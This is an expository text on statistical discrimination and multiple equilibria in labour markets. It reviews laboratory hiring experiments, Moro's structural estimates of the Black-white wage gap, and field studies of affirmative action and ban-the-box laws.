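*Discrimination in the Labor Market* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) reports a hiring experiment that closely follows Coate and Loury's model. In Amsterdam, 144 participants played in groups of four employers, four green workers and four purple workers for 50 rounds, with changing partners.

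In each round, workers drew an investment cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to invest. Those who invested had a 75% chance of a high test result, and those who did not had a 25% chance. A worker who was hired earned an extra 150 points. An employer earned 60 by hiring a worker who had invested, lost 40 by hiring one who had not, and earned 20 by hiring nobody. Hiring therefore made sense only if the employer was at least 60% sure that the worker had invested. Everyone could see a summary of earlier rounds, broken down by colour.

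When employers considered one applicant at a time, each colour had two possible equilibria. In one, nobody invests and employers hire nobody. In the other, workers invest if their cost is 75 or less, and employers hire those with a high result. Both colours invested at close to the 75% rate of the better equilibrium, although green and purple workers could have settled in different ones.

The experimenters then ran a version with other participants in which a green and a purple worker competed for each job. This links the groups and makes equal treatment unstable. In the equal equilibrium, about 55% of each colour invests, and an employer who sees two high results chooses between them at random. If employers come to think green workers are slightly more likely to have invested, they will hire the green worker every time both results are high. This gives green workers more reason to invest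 and purple workers less. Purple investment can fall to 28%, at which point even a purple worker with a high result is only 54% likely to be qualified, so employers stop hiring purple workers, who then stop investing.

For each group of participants, the table calls a colour disadvantaged if employers hired it less often after a high result.

| | Disadvantaged colour | Advantaged colour |
|---|---|---|
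| One applicant: invested | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| One applicant: hired after a high result | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| Two applicants: invested | 50.8% | 59.3% |
| Two applicants: hired after a high result | 52.3% | 78.1% |
| Two applicants: hired when both results were high | 25.6% | 66.2% |

Because de Haan and colleagues decided which colour to call disadvantaged after seeing the results, some gap was bound to appear. The gap in hiring after a high result was 3 percentage points without competition and 26 with it. In the second half of the competitive sessions, employers who saw two high results hired the advantaged worker 69% of the time and the disadvantaged one 19%. Green was ahead in 6 of the 12 groups and purple in the other 6, so the colours themselves did not determine who lost. In four of the six competitive groups, workers of the colour that had slightly lower investment at the start had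 fallen behind by about round 10 and never recovered. The published version, *Discrimination in the labour market* (2017), reports the same contrast between the two treatments.

Identical groups therefore diverged without prompting when they were linked, but not when they were separable. Both results are consistent with the selection of a Pareto-efficient equilibrium. Without competition, everyone does at least as well when both colours invest. With competition, the advantaged workers and the employers prefer the unequal equilibrium, so Pareto efficiency does not rule it out.

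The theory predicted that disadvantaged workers, whether purple or green, would stop investing altogether, but about 52% still invested in the second half of the experiment. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to employers who ignored colour. By their classification, 10 of the 24 employers in the competitive sessions did so, although they earned about 10% less as a result when both applicants had high results. Even the employers who discriminated usually hired the disadvantaged worker when that worker had the better result. With that many colour-blind employers, the theory predicts that 40% of disadvantaged workers will invest, which is closer to the observed rate. It is hard to infer from the treatment of green and purple workers how many employers would ignore race or gender in the same position.

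### Giving one group a worse past

Experimenters can also give groups unequal histories and then make their fundamentals equal. Anderson and colleagues describe a hiring game by Roland Fryer, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in which green workers drew investment costs between $0 and $0.50 for the first ten rounds, while purple workers drew costs between $0.50 and $1. After that, both groups drew costs between $0 and $1. Nobody told the participants about the difference or its removal. Green workers invested more and got more jobs during the first ten rounds of every session.

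Results varied between sessions after costs became equal. In one session, purple workers' investment jumped immediately, but employers took about ten more rounds to hire more of them because they could learn whether a worker had invested only by hiring that worker. Green workers stayed ahead for the rest of the session. Four of the six employers used colour in their decisions, for instance by hiring green workers but not purple ones when the evidence was mixed. In another session, purple workers overtook green ones and stayed ahead. The same reversal occurred in a classroom version that Fryer, Goeree and Holt designed for teaching (*Experience-Based Discrimination*, 2005).

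Anderson and colleagues' explanation is that the new costs looked low to purple workers and high to green ones, because the average cost had been $0.75 for purple workers and $0.25 for green workers and was now $0.50 for both. The earlier costs, which were meant to put purple workers at a disadvantage, therefore also gave them a temporary reason to invest more once costs were equal.

A group's size can give it a better reputation. In a 1987 experiment by Davis, which Anderson and colleagues also survey, participants saw random prizes from two populations with identical distributions, about 80% of them from the larger population. When participants could choose, they took about 60% of their draws from the larger population, though this effect was only weakly significant. The proportion rose to about 70% when they had a list of the best draw from each population in every round. More draws tend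 to produce a higher maximum, so people who remember the best candidates may overrate the group they have seen more of.

*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) reports an experiment that created a more lasting disadvantage. In 15 sessions in California, 268 participants played a version of the training game with no test. The table shows the payoffs when investing costs 200 tokens, with the worker's payoff first and the firm's second. Each token was worth one cent.

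| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | 1600, 1600 | 800, 1200 |
| Worker does not invest | 1400, 400 | 1200, 1200 |

Both sides prefer the equilibrium with investment and hiring, but each needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will do its part. For the first ten rounds, investing cost purple workers 600, so they did better not to invest whatever the firm did. Their cost then fell to 200, the same as for the other workers. Throughout the session, everyone could see how often workers of each colour had invested and how often firms had hired them.

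In the first ten rounds, about 90% of green workers and 9% of purple workers invested. Once costs were equal, the purple rate rose to between 50% and 75%, depending on the treatment, while the green rate stayed between 83% and 89%. Firms hired between 52% and 63% of purple workers and between 83% and 90% of green ones.

Dianat and colleagues describe this as coordination on the inefficient equilibrium for purple workers. Their figures support the weaker claim that a bad history held the group back. In the bad equilibrium nobody would invest, but only 8 of the 67 purple workers never invested in these rounds. The average rates are near those of the mixed equilibrium, in which two-thirds of workers invest and firms hire two-thirds of the time, but individual participants did not behave that way.

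Several differences in design may explain why the disadvantage persisted here but sometimes reversed in the game by Fryer, Goeree and Holt. Everyone knew the cost, so purple workers did not have to learn about it from a run of lucky draws. The averages on the screen kept the first ten rounds in view. Purple workers also had no test that could distinguish them from the rest of their group. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

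### Affirmative action imposed and removed

In the third stage of each session, Dianat and colleagues paid firms for hiring purple workers, whether or not the workers had invested. A payment of 200 made hiring a purple worker worthwhile if the firm thought the worker was at least 50% likely to have invested, while a payment of 900 made it worthwhile regardless. They then withdrew the payment and observed another ten rounds.

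| Share hired: green, purple | 200 for 10 rounds | 900 for 10 rounds | 200 for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple workers have higher costs | 91%, 14% | 90%, 17% | 84%, 10% |
| Costs are equal | 89%, 52% | 90%, 54% | 83%, 63% |
| Firms receive the subsidy | 73%, 70% | 72%, 86% | 69%, 85% |
| After the subsidy | 72%, 42% | 78%, 52% | 71%, 63% |

While the subsidy lasted, it closed or reversed the gap in hiring, and more purple workers invested. The gap returned afterwards. Even the payment of 900, which made one side's choice obvious for ten rounds as the first stage had, produced no lasting gain.

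The hiring gap was smaller after the 20-round subsidy than before it, which Dianat and colleagues see as a partial exception. The gap narrowed because firms hired fewer green workers, while they hired 63% of purple workers both before and after. The investment rate among purple workers rose from 75% before the subsidy to 88% during it, then fell to 67% afterwards. These sessions had also begun with a smaller gap than the others, so they are weak evidence that a longer policy works better.

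Beliefs changed much less than hiring did. Participants reported how likely they thought the other side was to invest or hire, and about 85% of their choices were optimal given those reports. Dianat and colleagues use firms' reports during the subsidy to calculate how often the firms would have hired purple workers without it. They get 42% and 47% in the two short treatments and 67% in the long one.

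The screens may have contributed to this because they showed averages over all previous rounds, including those in which purple workers had good reason not to invest. Combining the rates for each stage gives average purple investment of about 41%, 47% and 64% in the three treatments at the end of the subsidy, all below the two-thirds that firms needed once the payment stopped. Employers who looked only at recent rounds would have had good reason to keep hiring purple workers after the long subsidy. Participants were more optimistic about purple workers than the averages warranted, so they did not simply copy them, but their behaviour partly resembles Blume's second learning rule, in which all past cohorts count equally.

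In one respect, laboratory experiments make it too easy for a group to recover from a bad reputation. A participant who did not invest in one round can invest in the next, so the group's qualifications can improve at once. In Kim and Loury's model, they improve only as fast as older workers retire. A reputation that recovers slowly in an hour of play could take much longer to recover in a market where people train once in a career.

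Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, used experiments with a test to study two cases of Coate and Loury's theory. The theory predicts that a quota will end the stereotype in the first case and lead to a patronising equilibrium in the second. The experiments reproduced most features of the first case, but behaviour departed from the prediction in the second.

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, then added a case in which the quota should make the disadvantaged group less skilled, and removed the quota afterwards. Their 90 participants in Melbourne all played disadvantaged workers, while a computer played the employers and the other workers. The test had three possible results, as in Coate and Loury's simpler example. Getting the better job raised a worker's payoff from 50 to 150 points,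 and investing cost between 0 and 100 points.

| Predicted effect of the quota | Before: predicted, actual | During: predicted, actual | After: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the stereotype | 10%, 45% | 40%, 51% | 40%, 48% |
| Patronising, with more investment | 10%, 41% | 20%, 36% | 10%, 31% |
| Patronising, with less investment | 40%, 59% | 20%, 46% | 40%, 48% |

Workers invested more than the theory predicted in all nine cells. The quota did reduce investment in the case where the theory predicted it would, from 59% to 46%. In the middle case, the average fell although the theory predicted a rise.

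Before the quota, the computerised employers kept to a fixed standard however many participants invested. In the first case, they accepted unclear results from the advantaged group, only 40% of whom were qualified. Human employers who saw 45% of the disadvantaged group investing would have had reason to accept its unclear results too, and the stereotype might have ended without a quota. The experiment therefore tests how workers respond to discrimination, but not how workers and employers select an equilibrium together.

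Affirmative action encouraged investment in Dianat and colleagues' experiment but discouraged it in Feltovich and colleagues' last case, because only the latter had a test. Without a test, workers gain from investing only if the firm hires them, so a promise of a job makes investing more attractive. With a test, giving jobs to people who fail makes investing less worthwhile, as in the patronising equilibrium.

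### Whether people reach the best equilibrium

The classic evidence against assuming efficient selection comes from John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

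Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30, and if all choose 1, each earns $0.70. But someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 gets only $0.10. The groups began with a wide range of choices, and within a few rounds the lowest number in every group was 1. By the tenth round, most people were choosing 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

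Group size matters so much because a single cautious person lowers everyone's payoff. If each of the others has a 95% chance of choosing 7, the chance that they all do is 95% in a pair but only about 49% in a group of 15. Hiring is less sensitive to group size because a worker needs only one employer. If 95% of employers open skilled posts, the worker has a 95% chance of meeting one that does, however many employers there are. The failures in large groups are therefore a reason not to take efficiency for granted, but they do not imply that large labour markets will fail in the same way.

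In the hiring experiments, people often reached the better equilibrium. When de Haan and colleagues had employers consider one applicant at a time, both colours came close to it. In the experiment by Dianat and colleagues, the green workers also came close from the first stage onwards, although the bad equilibrium of that game is risk-dominant. Van Damme's test compares the product of the losses from leaving each equilibrium, which is 400 × 800 = 320,000 for the bad one and 200 × 400 = 80,000 for the good one. The green workers may have benefited from being compared with purple ones, since no session had green workers alone.

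After costs became equal, purple and green workers played the same game with the same firms, but purple workers did worse. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can explain both outcomes. Efficient selection describes behaviour fairly well in a small, simple hiring game when people have no bad history, but it fails for a group whose poor record everyone can see.

Communication can make the efficient equilibrium more likely. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross used a game in which a safe choice always paid 800, while a risky one paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, experienced players almost never reached the efficient equilibrium. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a choice first, and about nine times in ten when both could. Aumann's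 objection to such promises does not apply, because a player who intends to be safe gets 800 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by falsely promising to take the risk.

Messages can also help larger groups. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (2007), Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann let groups of nine send simple messages before playing games like Van Huyck's, and play converged quickly on the efficient equilibrium. Everyone in these groups could see the messages and act on them immediately. Purple workers and firms in the experiment by Dianat and colleagues could not exchange such messages, and all they could see of one another was the record of earlier rounds.

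## Field data and estimation: can the mechanism be found in real labour markets?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can observe wages, jobs and some measures of schooling, but not how difficult or expensive it would be for each person to acquire a skill, what employers believe or how accurate employers' tests are. They have to infer these from the same outcomes they want to explain.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

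The three-result example showed that self-confirming beliefs and higher qualifying costs for group B can produce the same gap. Employer distaste could also produce it.

| Explanation | B workers whose cost is below 0.6 | Employer's loss from distaste | Stable equilibria open to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming beliefs | 60% | none | 40% or 60% qualified |
| Higher costs of qualifying | 45% | none | 40% qualified |
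| Employer distaste | 60% | 0.3 | 40% qualified |

In the last row, an employer loses 0.3 whenever a B worker fills the better job. The employer then gains 0.7 instead of 1 from a qualified B worker and loses 2.3 instead of 2 on an unqualified one, so employers accept an unclear result only if the worker is at least 77% likely to be qualified. Even if 60% of B workers qualified, one with an unclear result would be only 75% likely to be qualified. Employers therefore refuse B workers with unclear results whatever they expect of the group. A change in expectations would help B workers only in the first of the three markets.

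The size of a wage gap is also a poor guide to its cause. In Lang, Manove and Dickens (2012), *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, firms post wages, workers choose where to apply, and each firm hires its most qualified applicant, choosing freely among equally qualified applicants. In this setting, a mild distaste for one group or a slight difference in productivity can produce a large wage gap. A large gap between groups with similar schooling is therefore not a sign that they are in different equilibria.

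One useful approach is to estimate costs, productivity and test accuracy from data, then check whether the model has more than one equilibrium at those values. If it has only one, then within that model beliefs alone cannot be holding a group back.

A researcher can also look at what happens after a temporary shock, such as a policy that the government later withdraws. If the fundamentals return to what they were but the outcome does not, the market has probably moved to another equilibrium. The difficulty is in showing that the fundamentals did return. Antonovics (2006), in *Statistical Discrimination and Intergenerational Income Mobility*, models parents who pay for their children's skills out of their own wages and cannot borrow against what the children will earn. Discrimination lowers a group's wages, so its parents invest less, and employers then have good reason to discriminate against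 the next generation. Two groups can remain unequal for ever even if each has only one equilibrium in every generation. A temporary policy that raised one generation's wages could have lasting effects here too, through family budgets, without anyone having switched between equilibria that were available at the same time. (The argument applies to race but not to gender, because parents have to pass their group identity on to their children.)

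The most direct evidence would be two labour markets with the same fundamentals and sharply different outcomes, like Myerson's two islands. But the markets would have to be very closely matched, because a small difference in fundamentals can produce a large difference in outcomes, as it does in Patty and Penn's model.

### Estimating a model that has several equilibria

The wage gap between Black and white American men narrowed considerably between the mid-1960s and 1980, then stopped narrowing. In a 1991 survey, John Donohue and James Heckman argued that longer and better schooling, migration out of the South and the departure of low-skilled Black men from the labour force could explain at most 65% of the reduction in earnings inequality. They conjectured that the economy might also have moved to a better equilibrium. *The Effect Of Statistical Discrimination On Black-White Wage Inequality*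 (Moro 2003) tests this idea by estimating a model with several equilibria. An earlier version in Moro's doctoral dissertation, *Statistical Discrimination in the Labor Market* (1997), lists every equilibrium found for each period.

Moro used weekly wages of full-time workers from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, for 1963 to 1992, grouped into ten three-year samples. Each sample has about 4,000 to 6,300 Black men and at least 49,000 white men. The model extends Moro and Norman's model, in which firms need both simple and complex work. It also allows workers to differ in ability and the accuracy of the employer's test to differ between the groups.

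Such a model is hard to estimate because the same parameters can predict several wage distributions. A researcher could compute every equilibrium for each trial set of parameters and keep whichever fits best, but this takes a great deal of computing, and a numerical search may miss some equilibria. Once the share of a group that has invested in skills is fixed, however, employers' best responses lead to only one wage distribution. Moro therefore used the wages to estimate that share, along with the accuracy of the test and the standard for complex work. The estimates then identify which equilibrium people played, so the researcher does not need a selection rule.

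To find the other equilibria, Moro also had to know how many men would have invested if the reward had been different. The second stage supplies this by assuming that the costs of investing are spread evenly over some range, and that the range is the same for both groups. Each group then gives one point on a straight line. In the 1990–92 sample, investing raised a Black man's expected pay by $202.60 a week, and 26.4% of Black men invested. For white men the figures were $243.40 and 37.3%. (All of Moro's amounts are in 1982–84 prices.) The slope of the line is

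(0.373 − 0.264) ÷ (243.4 − 202.6) ≈ 0.0027,

so an extra $10 a week would persuade about 2.7% of men to invest.

| | 1963–65 | 1978–80 | 1990–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men who invested | 17.9% | 26.6% | 26.4% |
| White men who invested | 33.3% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Black men's average weekly wage | $322 | $375 | $349 |
| White men's average weekly wage | $430 | $471 | $447 |
| Black wage as a share of white wage | 75% | 80% | 78% |

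In every period the model had four or five equilibria, including the one people played. Moro concludes that this was always the one with essentially the smallest wage gap. In 1963–65, for instance, moving to any other equilibrium in which Black men earned less than white men would have changed the ratio of their wages by less than one percentage point. Moro therefore concludes that self-fulfilling expectations did not make the gap worse, and that it must have narrowed because of changes in the fundamentals rather than a change of equilibrium.

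The dissertation's figures for 1966–68 complicate the claim about the smallest gap.

| Black men who invest | White men who invest | Black average wage | White average wage | Black average payoff | White average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $336 | $458 | $336 | $404 |
| 22% (played) | 36% | $338 | $458 | $307 | $404 |
| 53% | 25% | $476 | $443 | $391 | $409 |
| 59% | 17% | $556 | $425 | $460 | $401 |
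| 82% | 0 | $1,184 | $295 | $1,038 | $295 |

The payoffs are wages minus the cost of investing. In the equilibrium in the third row, Black men earn about 7% more than white men, whereas they actually earned 26% less. Both groups have a higher average payoff there than in the equilibrium that people played, although some individual white men would lose. An analyst who assumed that people play an equilibrium where neither group's average payoff can be raised without lowering the other's would therefore not have predicted the actual outcome. Moro's conclusion about the trend still holds, because people played an equilibrium of the same type in all ten periods.

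The first row also shows that Black men's average payoff is higher in every period when none of them invests than in the equilibrium that people played. This is surprising because in Coate and Loury's model a group always prefers the equilibrium in which more of its members qualify. Here, fewer than one in ten Black men did complex work, so if none invested, they would lose little in wages and save the whole cost of investing.

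The credibility of these other equilibria depends on the straight line, which passes through only two points for each period. The equilibrium in which 82% of Black men invest is far from both. In 1963–65 the two groups' rewards for investing differed by only $9 a week, so the line implies that $9 accounts for a difference of 15 percentage points in investment. The line also implies that nobody can invest for free, which makes it possible for a whole group not to invest. Moro's assumption that both groups have the same costs is also disputed. The model lets the groups differ in other respects, including how productive Black men are in complex work relative to simple work. But Moro notes that the same parameter could equally measure employers' tastes, so the estimates do not distinguish between these two explanations.

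Moro also treats the whole country as one labour market, in one equilibrium at a time. If employers in one city expected Black applicants to be skilled and employers in another did not, the estimates would blend the two. The study provides good evidence against a nationwide switch between equilibria, but much less evidence about whether local markets were in different equilibria.

Bart Hobijn and Carlos Medina reached a similar conclusion in *Is Discrimination Due to a Coordination Failure?* (2000). They tested whether identical groups are treated equally and attributed the gap more to differences in wage schedules. This is evidence against the kind of coordination failure in their model. It is weaker evidence against the wider theory, because in Moro's model employers who hold different self-confirming beliefs about two groups also pay them on different schedules.

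Other structural estimates suggest that distaste plays a role. *Discrimination and Skill Differences in an Equilibrium Search Model* uses a US survey that follows young people over time. Among high-school graduates, it estimates that Black workers are 9% less productive than white workers, that 53% of firms dislike employing Black workers, and that these firms' dislike is equivalent to 28% of a white worker's productivity. *Statistical Discrimination in a Search Equilibrium Model* finds that statistical discrimination alone cannot explain both the wage gap and the difference in job-loss rates between Black and white workers. These results depend on which explanations the modeller included. If a model includes distaste but not self-confirming beliefs, any effects of those beliefs will be attributed to distaste or productivity.

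### What would happen otherwise

Researchers need a selection rule to forecast which equilibrium people would play under a different policy, even if they did not need one to estimate which equilibrium people played in the past. Wages from 1992 reflect the rules and expectations of that year. If the government changed the rules, the model might again have several equilibria, and there would not yet be any data under the new rules to choose among them.

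Moro's best-known forecast, in its published version, is that Black workers' wages would have been more than 20% higher on average in a colour-blind society, where employers cannot see a worker's race. The dissertation gives similar figures. In 1990–92, the share of Black men who invested would have risen from 26.4% to 35.7% and their average wage from $349 to $437, while white men's average wage would have fallen from $447 to $437.

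This forecast is compatible with the finding that self-fulfilling expectations did not widen the gap, because the two results answer different questions. Moro found no better equilibrium of the usual kind for Black men to move to while employers could see race. Hiding race changes the game, because employers must then judge everyone by a single average. The gain comes partly from stronger incentives to invest and partly from pooling two groups that differ in the estimated fundamentals, since Black men who invested are estimated to have lower average skill than white men who did. The forecast is therefore closer to Phelps's kind of discrimination than to Arrow's.

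Moro also warns that the estimates include the effects of the anti-discrimination policies in force at the time. If affirmative action raised Black men's wages, the increase appears in the model as a change in productivity or costs. The forecast would then overstate what Black men would gain from a colour-blind society without such policies.

**Bounds.** A researcher who does not trust any selection rule can compute every equilibrium under the new policy and report the range of outcomes. If the data show which equilibrium people played before, the effect of the policy lies between the lowest new outcome minus the old one and the highest new outcome minus the old one. If the old equilibrium is also unknown, the range is wider:

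lowest after − highest before ≤ effect ≤ highest after − lowest before.

In the three-result example, 40% of B workers qualified before the quota, and between 40% and 60% qualify in the equilibria it permits. The quota's effect on the qualified share is therefore between 0 and 20 percentage points. A payment of slightly more than 0.2 to each B worker who gets the better job leaves B with only one equilibrium, in which about 75% qualify, so the effect is about 35 points under any selection rule.

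Bounds don't require an assumption about which equilibrium is played, but they can be too wide to use. At Moro's estimates for 1990–92, the model has four equilibria, in which Black men's average wages are $346, $349, $1,152 and $1,248 a week. Without a selection rule, the model implies only that the average will be between $346 and $1,248. Most people would dismiss the upper figures because they require almost all white men to do simple work, but dismissing them uses a selection rule. Theory can sometimes narrow the comparison. Moro and Norman find that a quota improves on the incentives in the most unequal equilibrium, whichever equilibrium follows, but this result is useful only to someone who thinks the group started in that equilibrium.

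### Whether employers' expectations affect workers

Researchers can test one link in the theory instead of estimating a whole model. For the theory to hold, employers' expectations must change what workers do. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) examines this link using data on 4,371 working days of 204 new cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. About 28% of the cashiers had names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin.

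The cashiers worked with different managers on different days. A computer program set their shifts and they could not choose them, so chance largely determined which manager each cashier worked with. Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which records how quickly a person can sort North African and French names together with words for good and bad employees. They then compared how the performance of minority cashiers and of other cashiers changed under more biased managers. This comparison removes the effect of a manager who is simply bad at the job.

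When they worked under biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, were less likely to stay after their shifts, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. The shops paid by time worked, so the bias cut minority cashiers' earnings by about 2.5%. Over all shifts, minority cashiers served about as many customers a day as their colleagues, but under unbiased managers they served 9% more.

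Half of the workers answered a later telephone survey. The minority cashiers among them did not say that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks, but they were less likely to remember those managers. Glover and colleagues think that biased managers spoke to minority cashiers less, and that the cashiers made less effort as a result.

If the firm wants the same average performance from everyone it hires, and bias lowers the performance of minority cashiers, it will set a higher hiring standard for them. This would explain why the minority cashiers it hired were better than their colleagues when nobody was biased against them. Glover and colleagues infer the higher standard from this pattern because their data begin only after hiring.

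The shop data are the clearest field evidence that an employer's low expectations can lower a worker's performance. But the cashiers already had their skills, whereas the workers in Coate and Loury's model decide whether to acquire any. Glover and colleagues also cannot entirely rule out that poor performance had caused some of the managers' bias, because the managers took the bias test about 17 months after the shifts in the data. Most of the managers, however, had been in their shops for more than ten years.

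This kind of link must also be strong to create a second equilibrium. If beliefs of 40% and 60% are both self-confirming, raising employers' belief from 40% to 60% must raise the share of qualified workers by the full 20 points. If workers always respond less than one for one, there is only one equilibrium, and low expectations merely enlarge a difference that has some other cause. The French study finds a response but does not measure it against employers' beliefs in a way that would show which case applies.

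### After affirmative action ends

A 1965 US executive order requires firms with sizeable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities at least in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Such firms employ about a quarter of American workers. The government often changes suppliers, so the rule covers many firms for only a few years. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) uses these changes in coverage between 1978 and 2004 to compare workplaces before the rule applied to them, while it applied, and after it stopped.

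In the five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the five years after the rule stopped applying to it, the share rose by another 0.8 points, and the effect was still visible more than a decade later. For comparison, Miller calculates that raising the Black share of the whole workforce by 0.8 to 1.3 points would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans in this period.

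An earlier study by Kurtulus found an effect of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within about four years. Miller attributes the difference to the comparison group. If a firm keeps hiring more Black workers after its contract ends, comparing current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors, hides much of the effect.

Miller finds little sign that firms kept up their efforts in the hope of winning another contract. Former contractors were no more likely to win a contract than firms that had never had one, and those that later won another showed no more persistence than those that did not.

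Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, studied American police and other law-enforcement agencies after discrimination lawsuits. Externally imposed affirmative action raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains did not erode in the 15 years after it ended. Officers hired under a quota may stay for decades, so some of the gain would have lasted even if hiring had returned to its old pattern. But long careers cannot explain why the Black share kept rising at the private firms.

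Both results look very different from the laboratory experiment by Dianat and colleagues, in which the hiring gap returned once the subsidy stopped. Miller says the persistence suggests several equilibria for the racial make-up of a firm's workforce. These differ from Coate and Loury's equilibria, because a worker does not know which firms will hold federal contracts, and one firm's rules hardly affect the reward for training in the wider market. The change must therefore have happened mainly inside the firms.

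Miller's explanation is that affirmative action led firms to invest in better ways of judging applicants, for example by training personnel staff, developing job tests or building links with schools and employment agencies. A firm that has paid for a better test has no reason to discard it when its contract ends. But the accuracy of the test is one of the fundamentals, so on this account the policy permanently changed the game, and the firm need not have moved between two equilibria of the same game. Miller has some evidence for this explanation but cannot exclude others, including that employers revised their beliefs about Black workers once they had hired more of them. That alternative would be closer to Lepage's account, in which employers stop learning about a group when they stop hiring from it.

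A policy that had no lasting effect would not disprove the theory. In Kim and Loury's model of reputation, a small or short subsidy fails to move a group out of a bad equilibrium even though a better one exists.

### Hiding criminal records

Laws against asking about criminal records early in hiring change what employers can see, and cities and states introduced them at different times. They are therefore well suited to testing for the effects that Patty and Penn describe. Most of the research, though, is about race, because employers who cannot see who has a conviction may guess from traits they can still see, such as race.

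In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or white. Many firms had never asked about criminal records, and these served as a comparison because the laws did not affect them. At firms that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterwards.

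Since the applicants were fictitious and alike on paper, differences in their skills cannot explain the change. Employers were treating race as a clue to criminal records, which they could no longer ask about, so this is strong evidence of statistical discrimination. It is weaker evidence of an equilibrium, because employers' beliefs are correct in equilibrium, and Agan and Starr think that employers were exaggerating the real racial difference in conviction rates. Fictitious applicants also cannot respond to the law by training more or less, so the experiment tests only the employers' half of the mechanism.

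In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen (2016) used differences in the timing and details of state and local ban-the-box laws to study actual employment. The laws reduced the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young Black men without a college degree and by 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. According to Deborah Kreuze's summary on the PBS website, employment rose significantly for older, low-skilled Black men and for highly educated Black women. This fits with employers avoiding the people they thought most likely to have a recent conviction and hiring others instead.

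Anne Burton and David Wasser re-examined these findings in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025). They corrected errors in the list of laws and ran the analysis on two national surveys. In the Current Population Survey, the estimates stayed close to the original ones. In the American Community Survey, they could no longer detect any effect. The results differ by more than chance would explain, and neither the make-up of the samples nor the way the surveys weight people seems to account for the difference. The American Community Survey is much larger, so a fall of about three points should have been easier to detect there. The evidence for an effect on callbacks is therefore stronger than the evidence for an effect on employment.

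Even if the original estimate is right, at least three explanations are consistent with it. Employers may have used race to guess who had a conviction, while everybody's skills stayed the same. The law may have removed the good equilibrium for young Black men by mixing those without a conviction into a pool that employers thought too risky. Or the good equilibrium may still have existed, but employers and applicants stopped expecting it. All three would lower the employment of young Black men, but only the last is a change in which equilibrium is selected.

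The timing of the effect might help distinguish them, because employers can change their callbacks at once but workers need years to change their skills. EconoFact, a website on economic policy, reports that the fall in Doleac and Hansen's data grew over time. Either falling investment in skills or employers' gradual compliance with the law could produce this pattern. Evidence that training fell among young Black men without convictions, and did not recover after a repeal, would be harder to explain without self-confirming beliefs.

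It would also help to know how the effect varied from place to place. A fall of 3.4 points in every labour market gives the same average as a fall of 34 points in one market in ten and none in the rest. The first pattern would suggest a small adjustment everywhere, while we would expect the second if a few markets had moved to a different equilibrium.
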